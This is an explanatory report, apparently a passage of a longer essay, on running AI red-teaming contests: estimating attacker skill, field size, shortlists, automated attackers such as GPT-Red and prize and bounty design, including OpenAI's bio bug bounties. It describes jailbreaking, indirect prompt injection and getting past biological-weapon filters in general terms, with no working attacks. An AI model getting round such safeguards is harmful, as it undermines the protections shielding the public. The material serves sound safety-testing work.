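Educational testers face a similar problem when students answer different questions. A common solution is the Rasch model, which *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies to AI agents that write software. It gives every test-taker an ability and every question a difficulty, and only the difference between the two affects the chance of success. For a contest it becomes:

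log-odds of a break = entrant's skill − target's difficulty

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. When skill equals difficulty, the log-odds are 0 and the chance of success is 50%. Each extra point of skill multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Suppose entrants P and Q have each made 100 attempts and found 20 breaks. P attacked only target 2, and Q attacked only target 1. They may be equally skilled and the targets equally hard, or P may be much better and target 2 much harder. No statistical method can distinguish these two cases, because nobody has attacked both targets. The organiser therefore gives each of them 100 attempts on the other target.

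| Entrant | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Q | 20 of 100 | 4 of 100 |

On target 1, P's odds are 60/40, or 1.5, which is six times Q's odds of 20/80, or 0.25. On target 2, P's odds are 0.25, again six times Q's odds of 4/96, or about 0.042. The natural logarithm of 6 is 1.79, so P is 1.79 points more skilled than Q. Comparing the columns in the same way shows that target 2 is 1.79 points harder than target 1.

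The model uses only the difference between skill and difficulty, so the organiser has to choose a zero point for the scale, usually by setting the average skill to zero. P's skill is then 0.90 and Q's is −0.90, and the difficulties are 0.49 for target 1 and 2.28 for target 2. For P on target 1, the log-odds are 0.90 − 0.49 = 0.41, or a 60% chance of success, which matches the observed rate. Real data would not fit as exactly. Even with 400 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of P's odds to Q's runs from about 3.5 to 10, and it would be wider if one person's attempts tend to succeed or fail together.

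The results from Timm and colleagues offer a rough check on whether skill and difficulty combine in this way. The odds of success were 50 times as high for expert combinations as for random ones on Grok, and 47 times as high on Gemini. A single odds ratio therefore fits both models well, although two models are too few to rule out coincidence. Comparing success rates instead makes expertise look far more valuable on Gemini, where expert combinations succeeded 26 times as often as random ones, compared with 12 times as often on Grok.

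LMSYS's *RedTeam Arena* (2024), a public jailbreaking game, ranks players with a version of this model. It splits a target's difficulty into one score for the language model and one for the phrase the player must get it to produce. With this split, the 2025 contest would need 66 difficulty scores (22 models and 44 behaviours) instead of 968, one for each pairing. This assumes that a behaviour that is hard to elicit from one model is equally hard, relative to other behaviours, to elicit from the rest.

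### Collecting the data and fitting the model

The organiser first needs a record of time and attempts. A platform can estimate active time from timestamps. Mulla and colleagues, for example, started a new session whenever a user paused for more than five minutes. This misses any thinking or testing done elsewhere, so it helps to ask entrants how many hours they spent and what software they used. Recording entrants' experience at the start also lets the organiser check later whether it predicted their results. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a red-teaming programme whose application form asked whether people were new to jailbreaking, part-time or hobbyists, or full-time bug-bounty hunters.

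Every entrant should attack some targets that the organiser assigns at random, which also widens coverage. Dziemian and colleagues came close to this with an interface that initially selected the first model on each entrant's randomly ordered list, but entrants could switch at once. An organiser with logs from a similar interface could start by analysing the attempts each entrant made before switching.

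The assigned targets should be neither too easy nor too hard. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) describes a contest with 11 challenges in which the median active player solved ten, and 213 of the 217 active players solved the introductory one. That introductory challenge is almost useless for comparing players' skill, as is a target that nobody breaks.

Single attempts are a poor unit for measuring skill because most of them fail. Reliably telling a 3% success rate from a 6% one takes about 750 attempts from each person. Organizers can compare entrants more efficiently by giving each one an hour on each assigned target and recording whether they broke it. This holds time constant, and on suitable targets perhaps half of the hours will end in success.

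The organiser can then estimate all the skills and difficulties at once with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, recommend adding a penalty for extreme scores, especially when there is little data. Without this penalty, an entrant who never succeeds gets an estimated skill of minus infinity. This would happen often, since 41% of Crucible users never solved a challenge. The standard fit also assumes that skill is constant, so a simple way to check whether people improved is to fit each week separately.

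If everyone attacks every target equally often, the model isn't needed to rank people. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on security tasks, every agent tried each of 250 tasks four times, and the estimated abilities ranked the agents in the same order as their plain success rates. The model becomes useful when there are gaps in the data. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fitted it to results in which some agents had not tried some tasks. In 94% of pairs of one success and one failure from those results, the model gave the success the higher probability.

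That figure covers only tasks that agents had tried. In a contest, people may avoid targets that don't suit them, and the model will then overestimate their general skill. Comparing estimates from assigned and freely chosen targets would reveal this. The model also gives each person a single skill score, although someone may be excellent at hiding instructions in web pages and mediocre at attacking in a chat. With enough data, the organiser can estimate those skills separately.

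A good way to test the model is to fit it without the final week's data and check how well it predicts that week's results on assigned targets. If the predictions are accurate, the organiser can use the model to estimate how many breaks each person would have found with equal hours on the same targets, then recalculate the effective number of contributors. If that number rises from 60 to 300 in a field of 464, most of the concentration came from hours and choice of target. If it stays near 60, the contest depends on a few unusually skilled people.

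## Deciding how many attackers to admit, and which

When a contest depends on a few unusually skilled people, admitting more entrants makes it more likely that one of them takes part. But a larger field lowers each entrant's chance of winning, which may lead them to put in less effort. An organiser has to judge which effect will be larger.

In *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, Terwiesch and Xu (2008) studied a company that posts a technical problem and rewards the best solution. They showed that the company can gain from a larger field even though each person works less hard as the number of rivals grows, because it receives more varied solutions and needs only the best one. Earlier economists had tended to recommend small fields because of the drop in effort.

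### How the best result grows with the field

The size of that gain depends on how unequal people's totals are. In a field of n people, the best total x is usually close to the level that one person in n exceeds. Under a power law, the fraction of people above x falls as x^(−g). Setting this fraction to 1/n shows that the expected best total grows in proportion to n^(1/g). If g is 1.63, a value from bug bounties, ten times as many entrants multiply the expected best total by 10^(1/1.63), or about 4.1.

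The gain is far smaller if totals follow a bell curve. The best of 100 entrants is then on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. If the average entrant finds 10 breaks and the standard deviation is 3, going from 100 entrants to 1,000 raises the expected best total from 17.5 to 19.7.

A larger contest may still be worse if every entrant works less. The last column of this table shows how far every entrant's output could fall before increasing the number of entrants from 100 to 1,000 would no longer raise the best total.

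| Distribution of totals | Best of 1,000 relative to best of 100 | Fall in output that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, mean 10, standard deviation 3 | 1.13 times | 11% |
| Power law, g = 3 | 2.2 times | 54% |
| Power law, g = 2 | 3.2 times | 68% |
| Power law, g = 1.63 | 4.1 times | 76% |
| Power law, g = 1.2 | 6.8 times | 85% |

A slight loss of motivation is enough to make the larger field worse with a bell curve, but with a heavy tail people would have to cut their output by more than half. They might do so. If everyone worked in proportion to their chance of winning, having ten times as many entrants would cut their output by 90%, and the larger field would be worse in every row. The case for open entry therefore depends on how people respond to competition.

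### When only the best single find counts

The table covers one person's total. An organiser who wants to find one severe weakness cares about the best single attack instead. Reduced effort harms that less than it harms the total.

*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) models a contest for a single prize in which equally able people pay for each attempt and stop when they are satisfied. If attempts are unlimited, each person stops at the first result in the top Nc/W of what an attempt can produce, where N is the number of entrants, c the cost of an attempt and W the prize. Suppose the prize is $1,000 and an attempt costs $10 worth of time. Ten entrants would each hold out for a result in the top 10%, which takes ten attempts on average, while 50 entrants would each settle for one in the top 50%, which takes two. In both cases the field makes about 100 attempts, and their combined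 cost equals the prize.

Adding entrants divides the same amount of searching among more of them. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that two is the best number of entrants under these conditions, but the advantage can be small. If the value of an attempt follows a power law with g = 1.63, their formulas imply that the winning result would be only about 6% better on average with two entrants than with 50.

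When the number of attempts is limited, as in a two-week contest, two entrants are no longer always best, and heavy tails favour larger fields. If each attempt also takes little effort, adding a rival can make entrants more selective, so they search longer before settling. Once the field is large enough, the discouraging effect of more rivals again outweighs this one.

All attackers in this model are equally able, so a larger field never brings in someone with unusual talent. The chance of finding such a person is the main reason to recruit widely for a red-teaming contest, and leaving it out biases the comparison towards small fields.

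### Evidence from programming contests

The best data on how people respond to rivals come from TopCoder, a website where programmers compete in timed problem-solving contests. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani analysed 9,661 of these contests in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (2011). An earlier version, *Parallel Search, Incentives and Problem Type*, explains that TopCoder assigned elite developers to contests. Assignment matters because programmers who pick their own contests may avoid crowded ones or prefer easy ones, and the number of rivals would then partly reflect how hard the problem is.

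As in Terwiesch and Xu's theory, adding competitors reduced effort across the field but made an exceptional solution more likely. Boudreau and colleagues judged a problem's uncertainty by how many areas of knowledge it drew on. The loss of effort outweighed the benefit on less uncertain problems, but on more uncertain ones it was smaller, and adding competitors improved the best result.

Attacking a newly released model when no method is known resembles the uncertain problems in TopCoder's contests. Producing another thousand breaks on a model that everyone already knows how to attack is closer to routine work, where a large field mainly reduces each attacker's share of the rewards. The comparison is loose, though, because TopCoder's contests were short and their problems had known solutions.

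Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) studied 2,775 contestants across 755 TopCoder contests with random assignment. Most contestants performed worse when TopCoder added competitors, but the most skilled performed better. This is probably because contestants of middling ability have little hope of a prize in a crowded field, while those near the top now have close rivals and must work harder to win.

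In a skewed contest, this pattern would further increase the top attackers' share of the breaks. If a larger field had led the top 50 in the 2025 agent contest to find 10% more breaks and everyone else to find 10% fewer, the total would hardly have changed, but the top 50's share would have risen from 51% to 56%. An organiser who looked only at the total would not notice that most people were finding fewer breaks. This could reduce coverage if those people would have tried different methods.

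### What happens when a star enters

Other entrants may try less hard when the strongest ones take part. Brown (2011), in *Quitters Never Win*, compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, then the dominant player. She found that other highly skilled players needed about 0.8 more strokes over a tournament when he played, and she attributed this to reduced effort. Connolly and Rendleman later re-examined the golf data and disputed her method and conclusion.

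The golf results are disputed, so they are a weak reason to exclude stars from a red-teaming contest. Golfers who have already travelled to a tournament also have little reason to give up, while someone attacking a chatbot at home can stop at any time. The TopCoder results are better evidence because they come from random assignment, and they suggest that effort falls among competitors in the middle of the field but not among the leaders.

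Stars can also keep others from entering. Archak, an economist then at New York University, studied TopCoder's longer software-development contests, where contestants could see who had registered and each person's rating. Highly rated contestants tended to register early for the projects they wanted, which deterred rivals from entering those contests. Registrants did not have to submit, so a star could deter rivals without submitting anything.

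That may be efficient on a site with many projects, because it spreads the best people across them. It doesn't help a contest with one set of targets, where the deterred people have no other project to join. An organiser can reduce the problem by keeping the list of registrants private, showing only aliases on the leaderboard and giving newcomers their own division. A fixed payment for each break also helps, because one entrant's success then doesn't reduce another's reward.

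None of this justifies turning away a strong attacker when the aim is to find a severe weakness. Without that person, the organiser could miss the only break that matters, and the attackers who would otherwise have been discouraged might find nothing comparable.

### Thirty-five bug bounty programmes

Bug bounties show how entry changes over months and years, though on ordinary software. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) collected the rewards that 35 public programmes paid between late 2013 and February 2016 through HackerOne, where companies pay outsiders to report security flaws. Another 45 public programmes did not disclose their rewards. The data cover only paid reports, so they don't show failed searches or how long anyone spent searching.

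Within a programme, the number of paid bugs per researcher followed a power law with a tail exponent of 1.63. At that exponent, the top 2.5% of researchers would account for about 24% of the paid bugs, compared with 51% of the breaks in the 2025 agent contest. The figures measure different things because bounty programmes usually pay only the first person to report a bug, while the contest credited everyone who broke a target.

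Maillart and colleagues also found that the power law has a cut-off, which limits how many bugs one person finds in a programme. Their text puts it at about 40 bounties per person, but the caption of the chart that shows it gives 400. If the power law holds exactly from one bug upwards, a field of about 400 people should include one who reaches 40, and recruiting more would add people near the limit without raising the best person's total. With a cut-off of 400, the best total would keep growing until the field had about 17,000 people.

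#### Do more researchers find more bugs?

Programmes with more researchers found more bugs, and slightly more per researcher. The number of bugs grew as enrolment to the power 1.10 (± 0.03), so programmes with ten times as many researchers found 12.6 times as many bugs, or 26% more per person. Maillart and colleagues suggest that each researcher brings a different mindset and may draw in others.

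The extra 26% could have other explanations. The figure comes from comparing different programmes, and a company that attracts ten times as many researchers probably has more software to attack and may pay better. A heavy tail could also produce part of the effect, because a small group usually has none of the rare people who find dozens of bugs, so its average tends to be lower than a large group's even if nobody influences anybody else. A heavy tail is still a reason to recruit more people, but an organiser can't assume that ten times as many entrants in the same contest would produce 12.6 times as many breaks.

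#### How quickly do discoveries slow down?

Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a launch and then declined roughly as t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch. On that curve, the rate falls to 40% of its week 1 level by week 10 and to about 20% after a year. But the rate in Twitter's programme stayed almost constant, and the rate in the Russian social network VKontakte's programme peaked months after launch.

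Activity declines partly because researchers leave. For a researcher who stays with one programme, the chance of finding another bug falls faster than the accumulated reward grows. Maillart and colleagues estimate that the expected payoff falls as k^(−0.45), where k is the number of bugs found, so it is about a third as high at the tenth bug as at the first. Across all programmes, the expected payoff rises slightly, as k^0.19, which gives researchers a reason to move on. In a regression, each new programme launched in a month was associated with roughly one to two fewer reports to each existing programme that month. Two AI contests that open in the same week may likewise compete for the same few attackers.

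Maillart and colleagues recommend recruiting new researchers instead of working to retain those who have already done well. They criticise Uber for using its programme to pick hires, which treats researchers as interchangeable. In their view researchers complement each other, because each can find only a limited number of bugs and others have to find the rest.

Their data do not fully establish this. A researcher who stops at five bugs may have run out of ideas, or may have left for a newer programme where bugs are easier to find. For the posted targets, the five leaders of the 2025 agent contest were interchangeable. The argument for recruiting new attackers is stronger when entrants choose what to look for, as in an open bounty, than when the organiser has already listed every target.

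### The case for a shortlist

Some recent theory supports admitting very few people. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers an organiser who knows how able every applicant is, admits only the best and tells them that they have qualified. In this model, an organiser who wants the best possible performance from one person should admit two people and give the whole budget to the winner. Each finalist knows that the other is also strong, so neither can expect to win with little effort, and each has a better chance of winning than in a larger field.

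In *When Everyone Can Submit*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) change the 2025 model so that finalists also learn the ability of the best person who was left out. Admitting two finalists is still ideal for the best individual performance, but that performance is now 4/3 of what open entry would produce, whereas in the 2025 model the advantage grows with the logarithm of the number of applicants.

The results for total performance differ even more. In the 2025 model, the best shortlist is at most about 32% of applicants when there are many applicants. In the 2026 model, any shortlist size gives the same total. An organiser who wants as many breaks as possible therefore can't rely on this theory to choose a shortlist size, because the result depends on what finalists know about the applicants left out.

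A more basic problem is that both models assume ability and effort fully determine performance, so nobody stumbles on a surprising method or finds something a stronger attacker missed. Both also assume that the organiser can judge ability before the contest begins. The 2026 paper reports that its results hold up in simulations with imperfect assessments, but an organiser may have no useful assessment when the targets are new. Past rankings are an imperfect guide too, since a shortlist drawn from the main leaderboard of the 2025 agent contest would have left out some of the fastest attackers.

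A shortlist does reduce the work of judging, and it makes vetting and confidentiality agreements feasible. The 2026 paper cites a sharp rise in competition on the contest platforms Kaggle and Freelancer since ChatGPT appeared, which makes judging slower and more expensive. Red-teaming organisers who use human judges for appeals face the same problem.

With a small panel, an organiser can also buy a known amount of work. The seven professionals in *Render Before Reading* cost about $20,000, or about $139 an hour. They produced 386 attacks that succeeded against at least one model, or about $52 per successful attack. To compare three systems fairly, an organiser can give the same experts equal time on each, which is much harder to arrange with volunteers who come and go.

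### The case for outsiders

The strongest evidence for open entry concerns scientific problems. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 problems that companies had posted on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions. More than 12,000 scientists took part. Scientists were more likely to submit a winning solution the further their field was from the problem's. Women also did better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani linked to women's position outside the scientific establishment.

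These companies had presumably consulted people in the obvious field before posting a problem, so the posted problems were ones those people had failed to solve. An AI developer that has already used its own security team is in a similar position, and admitting more attackers with the same background may add little.

A chemist probably attempts a biology problem only when she has a promising idea, while biologists may attempt it routinely. The people who submitted solutions were therefore a selected group, and the result does not mean that a randomly chosen outsider is better than an expert. An organiser can benefit from this selection by letting outsiders volunteer instead of assigning non-experts to the work.

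Inviting people by reputation can fail even when the organiser knows the field well. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe inviting developers of AI agents to a hacking contest.

| Type of team | Invited | Accepted | Came without an invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security start-ups | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Researchers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Leading AI developers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
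| Individuals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Only two of the 14 invitations led to an entry, while four teams entered uninvited. The highest-placed AI team, an uninvited start-up, spent about 500 hours preparing and solved 19 of the 20 problems. An individual who spent 17 hours preparing an agent solved the same number. The problems were too easy to show which of the two was better, but an organiser who chose entrants only from a list of well-known firms would have missed both.

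Outsiders may find it harder to contribute than they once did. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that setting up attacks on agents now takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, but that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could probably become fairly competent without years of experience. The company's Arena community has about 15,000 members on Discord, but he said it would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep people engaged. The new Arena offers training certificates, beginners' challenges between major contests, and a way for top performers to join private testing work.

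A contest can combine open entry with a shortlist by running an open stage followed by a private one. The open stage suits an organiser who wants wide coverage or hopes to find someone unexpected, and the private stage concentrates effort on hard or sensitive targets. Someone can get through a single qualifying round by luck, so results from several rounds are a better basis for selection. It also makes sense to reserve some places in the private stage for people with unusual methods, even if they found few breaks, because otherwise everyone on the panel may attack in the same way.

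### Automated attackers as entrants

An organiser now also has to decide whether to admit AI systems, which can keep attacking for days. They have improved quickly in conventional hacking contests. In June 2025, Anthropic entered its model Claude in an invitation-only contest with about 180 teams from technology companies. Claude solved 13 of 30 problems in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

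By February 2026, *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* had reported that the best of 12 agent configurations would have come second among the top ten human teams in a live contest, for $96 in model fees. Some problems were hard for people but easy for agents, and others were the reverse. In August, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that teams using AI were faster on the training platform Hack The Box, but the best human team solved more problems.

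#### People against a search program in 2025

Attacking an AI model is a different task, and the comparison has shifted further there. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked ten models protected by five defences. They also ran an automated search that used a language model to propose and improve attacks. The contestants and the automated search attempted the same 29 scenarios, each combining a model, a task and usually a defence.

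At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios. The automated search succeeded in 20 of them (69%), with up to 800 queries for each scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of the three succeeded in about 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

The search therefore did about as well as a very strong individual but clearly worse than the crowd. The best individual broke about seven fewer scenarios than the crowd, which supports admitting many attackers if the organiser wants coverage. Nasr and colleagues point out that the comparison was uneven, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario independently while the search had one run. The search's results also varied greatly between runs, so several runs might have closed part of the gap.

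#### Comparisons from 2026

By July 2026, OpenAI had trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to attack other models. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a test of the model against OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in a copy of the indirect prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers.

The human figure probably understates what a contest can find. The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes the comparison as between average attack success rates, so 13% would be the result of a typical human attack. The best entrants, or all of them together, would presumably have succeeded in more scenarios. GPT-Red could also test and revise its attacks against the target model, and it had trained against OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5. An ordinary GPT-5.5 with no chance to test its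 attacks did about as well as the human average.

A comparison that Anthropic published in October 2026 is stricter because it uses the best human result. Between April and September, the company had paid outsiders to get past the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It then gave an automated red-teaming system the same eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

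Anthropic wanted its automated system to outperform the hundreds of people in its bounty programme combined, and it judged the system's findings more substantial overall. If a contest uses a fixed list of questions, an organiser with a system this good can no longer justify admitting many people by arguing that they are stronger attackers.

People may still be better at noticing targets that the organisers should have listed. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than humans at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. In the comparisons with GPT-Red and with Anthropic's system, the organisers had already chosen the scenarios or questions, so these tests don't measure who is better at finding an unexpected weakness without a list of targets.

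#### Setting rules for automated entrants

It makes sense to run the available automated attackers before the contest opens. The organiser can then remove the targets they break easily, or pay less for them, and spend the human prize money on the rest. If automated systems compete with people for the same prizes, they may discourage people just as a star attacker would. A separate ranking for automated entrants avoids this and still allows a comparison if the organiser gives both groups the same targets and records their attempts.

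Many entrants will use AI anyway, so organizers need to set rules for how much is acceptable. Kahn reports that Gray Swan requires a human to direct each agent in its current contest. If entrants ignore an agent that is doing things it shouldn't, Gray Swan bars them from that contest and future ones.

Automated entrants also make it harder to count attackers. Ten people who run the same model with similar instructions may all fail on the same targets, so they add much less variety than ten people working independently. Wallace and colleagues saw a related problem in early experiments, where an attacker trained against a single model often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many different models reduced this. An organiser can check for overlap by comparing the targets each automated entrant broke and the methods it used. If a second system breaks only what the first one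 did, its place is better given to a system with a different underlying model, or to a person.

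## Setting the prizes

Prizes influence whether the right people enter a contest and whether they work on the questions the organiser wants answered. Opening the contest to everyone doesn't ensure either. Five prize schemes are common, and organisers often combine them.

| Scheme | Who has a reason to enter | Aim it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | People who think they could be the best | Finding one severe weakness | Almost everyone works for nothing |
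| Graded rank prizes | Strong and middling attackers with time to spare | Collecting many examples | Extra work pays only if it changes an entrant's rank |
| Pay per break | Persistent people and anyone with a script | Collecting many examples | Easy breaks earn as much as hard ones |
| First-finder bounty | Specialists and fast attackers | Finding one severe weakness, or wide coverage if every target has its own bounty | The second finder earns nothing |
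| Newcomer prizes | People who have never taken part | Wider coverage, and more attackers for later contests | Regulars may open second accounts |

None of these suits an organiser who wants to compare systems fairly, because entrants will work on whichever system earns them the most for their time. Paying people to spend equal hours on each system allows a fairer comparison.

### One prize or several

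Moldovanu and Sela (2001) studied contests in which entrants know their own ability but not their rivals', and the organiser wants as much total effort as possible from a fixed budget. If each extra hour of effort is no harder for entrants than the one before, the organiser should put the whole budget into a first prize. If each extra hour is harder, several prizes may be better. Someone who attacks models after work fits the second case, since a tenth hour in a week is harder to spare than the first, while someone who leaves a script running overnight is closer to the first case.

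In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's search model, by contrast, the way the money is divided between ranks does not affect the average number of attempts, as long as last place pays nothing. Entrants all keep trying until they reach the same cut-off, so one who only just reaches it is sure to finish last. Whether she stops there or tries again therefore depends on the last-place prize and the average prize. In the earlier example, ten entrants competing for a total of $1,000 made an average of ten attempts each, and they would still do so if the top five shared the money. If the organiser guarantees everyone $20 out of the same $1,000, the average falls to eight attempts, because only $800 depends on the results.

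Ozdenoren and Erkurt also find that the best total prize is larger when the value of an attempt has a heavier upper tail, even if the average value stays the same. An organiser looking for a rare, severe weakness should therefore offer a larger total prize than an organiser collecting ordinary examples.

The best way to divide the prize money also depends on whether people know in advance how well they will do. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) summarises two earlier results. Ghosh and Kleinberg found that several equal prizes attract the most entrants when people know the quality of their work before entering. Sarne and Lepioshkin found that a single prize attracts the most when people learn it only afterwards. Someone about to attack a new model for the first time usually doesn't know how well they will do.

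A single prize could discourage contestants when the field is large, but perhaps not the strongest ones. In Terwiesch and Xu's model, everyone works less hard as the field grows. Körpeoğlu and Cho (2018) revisited that model and showed that the most expert solvers may work harder instead, because a larger field raises the performance needed to win. This fits results from TopCoder, where extra competitors improved the performance of the most skilled contestants.

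Few field experiments vary only the prize structure. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) ran one in an innovation contest with a life sciences company. Some participants competed for a single prize and others for the same total shared among the ten best entries. The single prize produced significantly more novel work, and the difference was much larger for teams than for individuals. This supports a single large prize when the organiser wants an unfamiliar kind of attack. The finding is little help to an organiser who wants thousands of examples, because it concerns novelty rather than volume.

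### A model of a first-finder bounty

Gersbach and colleagues model a search for one hidden object, which could be a universal jailbreak. The sponsor invites n people, and each decides whether to search. Searching costs each person a different amount, which the others don't know. Everyone who searches has the same probability q of finding the object. If several people find it, the sponsor gives the whole prize to one of them, chosen at random.

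People search if they expect to win more than it costs them. This creates an entry threshold: everyone whose cost is below a certain level searches, and everyone else stays away. All searchers are equally likely to win, so each one's chance is the probability P that somebody finds the object, divided by the expected number of searchers. Someone exactly at the threshold expects to break even:

threshold cost = prize × P / expected number of searchers

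If F is the fraction of people whose costs are below the threshold, the expected number of searchers is nF. The probability that a given person searches and succeeds is qF, so the probability that at least one of the n people succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − qF)^n

Inviting more people can make discovery less likely. More people could search, but each has a smaller chance of winning, so the threshold falls and those with higher costs drop out. In one example from the paper, almost everyone's cost is close to the value of the prize and anyone who searches is certain to succeed. The probability of discovery falls from 31.1% with two invited people to 29.2% with four before rising again. Gersbach and colleagues prove that inviting more people cannot lower the probability if the object is hard enough to find, as a universal jailbreak on a well-defended model probably is.

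#### Why an unlimited crowd can fail

As the crowd grows, the cost threshold falls until only people with the lowest costs still search. If some people would search for free, the probability of discovery approaches 100%. If everyone needs some payment, the probability stays below 100%, because people stop entering once their expected winnings no longer cover their costs. In another example from the paper, each searcher has a 50% chance of success and costs start at a quarter of the prize. The probability of discovery is 48% with ten invited people and 79% with 2,000, and it can't exceed 80% however many people are invited.

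The limit has a simple formula. Let m be the expected number of people who find the object, which is q times the expected number of searchers. In a very large crowd, the probability that nobody finds it is e^(−m), so P = 1 − e^(−m). Putting this into the break-even condition, with the lowest cost as the threshold, gives

(1 − e^(−m)) / m = cost / (q × prize)

Gersbach and colleagues state the same condition in terms of the number of searchers instead of the number of finders.

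Suppose q is 2% and the lowest cost is $400. Someone searching alone would expect to win 2% of the prize, so nobody searches unless the prize is above $20,000. With a prize of $25,000, the right-hand side is 400 / (0.02 × 25,000) = 0.8. The equation holds when m is about 0.46, which gives a 37% probability of discovery.

| Prize | Expected searchers | Probability of discovery | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
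| $20,000 or less | 0 | 0% | $0 |
| $25,000 | 23 | 37% | $9,300 |
| $30,000 | 44 | 58% | $17,500 |
| $50,000 | 112 | 89% | $44,600 |
| $100,000 | 248 | 99% | $99,300 |

Raising the prize slightly above the minimum has a large effect, but the second $50,000 adds only ten percentage points. The best prize also grows much more slowly than the value of the discovery. The formula in *Crowdsearch* gives a best prize of about $51,000 for a sponsor who values this discovery at $200,000, and about $80,000 for one who values it at $1 million.

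The 2% and the $400 are made-up figures, and organisers rarely know the real ones. The model also treats each person's success or failure as independent. If many of them use the same AI tool, 112 searchers may be only as effective as a much smaller number working independently.

### When only a few people can find the weakness

An average success rate of 2% can mean that everyone has a 2% chance, or that one person in 50 is certain to succeed and the others have no chance. If nobody knows which kind of person they are, the table above is right in both cases.

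If capable people know they are capable, much smaller prizes will persuade them to search for breaks. Each of them needs only a reasonable chance of winning more than $400, and the others won't bother to enter. The organiser then has to reach the capable people. Among 100 randomly chosen people, there is a 13% chance that none is capable, and no prize can change that. Practice targets with quick feedback help because they let people discover that they are good at finding breaks before committing much time.

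Sometimes only a handful of people have a realistic chance of finding a break. Suppose there are five, each with a 20% chance of success, and a serious search costs each of them $4,000 worth of time. A prize of about $30,000 is enough for all five to search, and the probability of discovery is 67%. Raising the prize to $60,000 leaves it at 67%, since nobody else can help. Finding a sixth such person would raise it to 74%. A larger prize might persuade the five to search for longer, but the model leaves this out because each person in it either searches or doesn't.

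Gersbach and colleagues also let the chance of success vary from person to person. People with a better chance are willing to search at a higher cost, so a bounty partly selects for ability without vetting. Inviting only those with the best chance can raise or lower the probability of discovery, depending on how costs are distributed.

### Why the sponsor may not want to maximise discovery

Gersbach and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total of prize money, a single prize gives the highest probability of discovery. Anyone who finds the object has a chance at the first prize, but a second prize is paid only if another person finds it too. Moving money from the first prize to the second therefore makes searching less attractive.

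The sponsor may still do better with two prizes, because it often doesn't have to pay the second. Suppose there are two potential searchers, each with a search cost equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000. Anyone who searches is certain to succeed, and the discovery is worth $20,000 to the sponsor. The figures are from the paper, scaled up to dollars.

| Prizes | Probability of discovery | Average payout | Sponsor's average gain |
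|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 for one finder | 89% | $8,889 | $8,889 |
| $7,500 and $2,500 | 84% | $7,200 | $9,600 |

But a single prize of about $8,570 would give the sponsor the same $9,600. Splitting the money helps only because $10,000 was too much to offer, so a sponsor who can choose the amount freely doesn't need a second prize in this model. The argument applies to one weakness at a time, and an organiser who wants coverage can put a separate bounty on each target.

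#### In-house testing during a bounty

A developer's own testing can also discourage outsiders. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

In the earlier example, a $50,000 bounty gave an 89% probability of discovery. Suppose an in-house team searches at the same time and has a 50% chance of finding the weakness, and the developer pays no bounty if the team finds it. For outsiders, this has the same effect as halving the prize, so their chance of finding the weakness falls to 37%. The overall probability of discovery is then 69%, lower than the 89% without an in-house team.

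The developer can avoid this by finishing its own search first and announcing that the bounty covers only what remains. Outsiders would again be competing for the full $50,000, and the overall probability would be about 95%. That figure is optimistic, because a weakness that an expert team missed is probably harder to find than average.

### OpenAI's biology bounty

OpenAI's bounties for biological risk follow the first-finder model closely. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which opened in July, covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. Entrants had to find one prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set the same kind of task a month later and offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using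 several prompts.

By April 2026, the task was shorter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that worked on five questions, with no separate prize for using several prompts. When OpenAI made the bounty a standing programme in July, it raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

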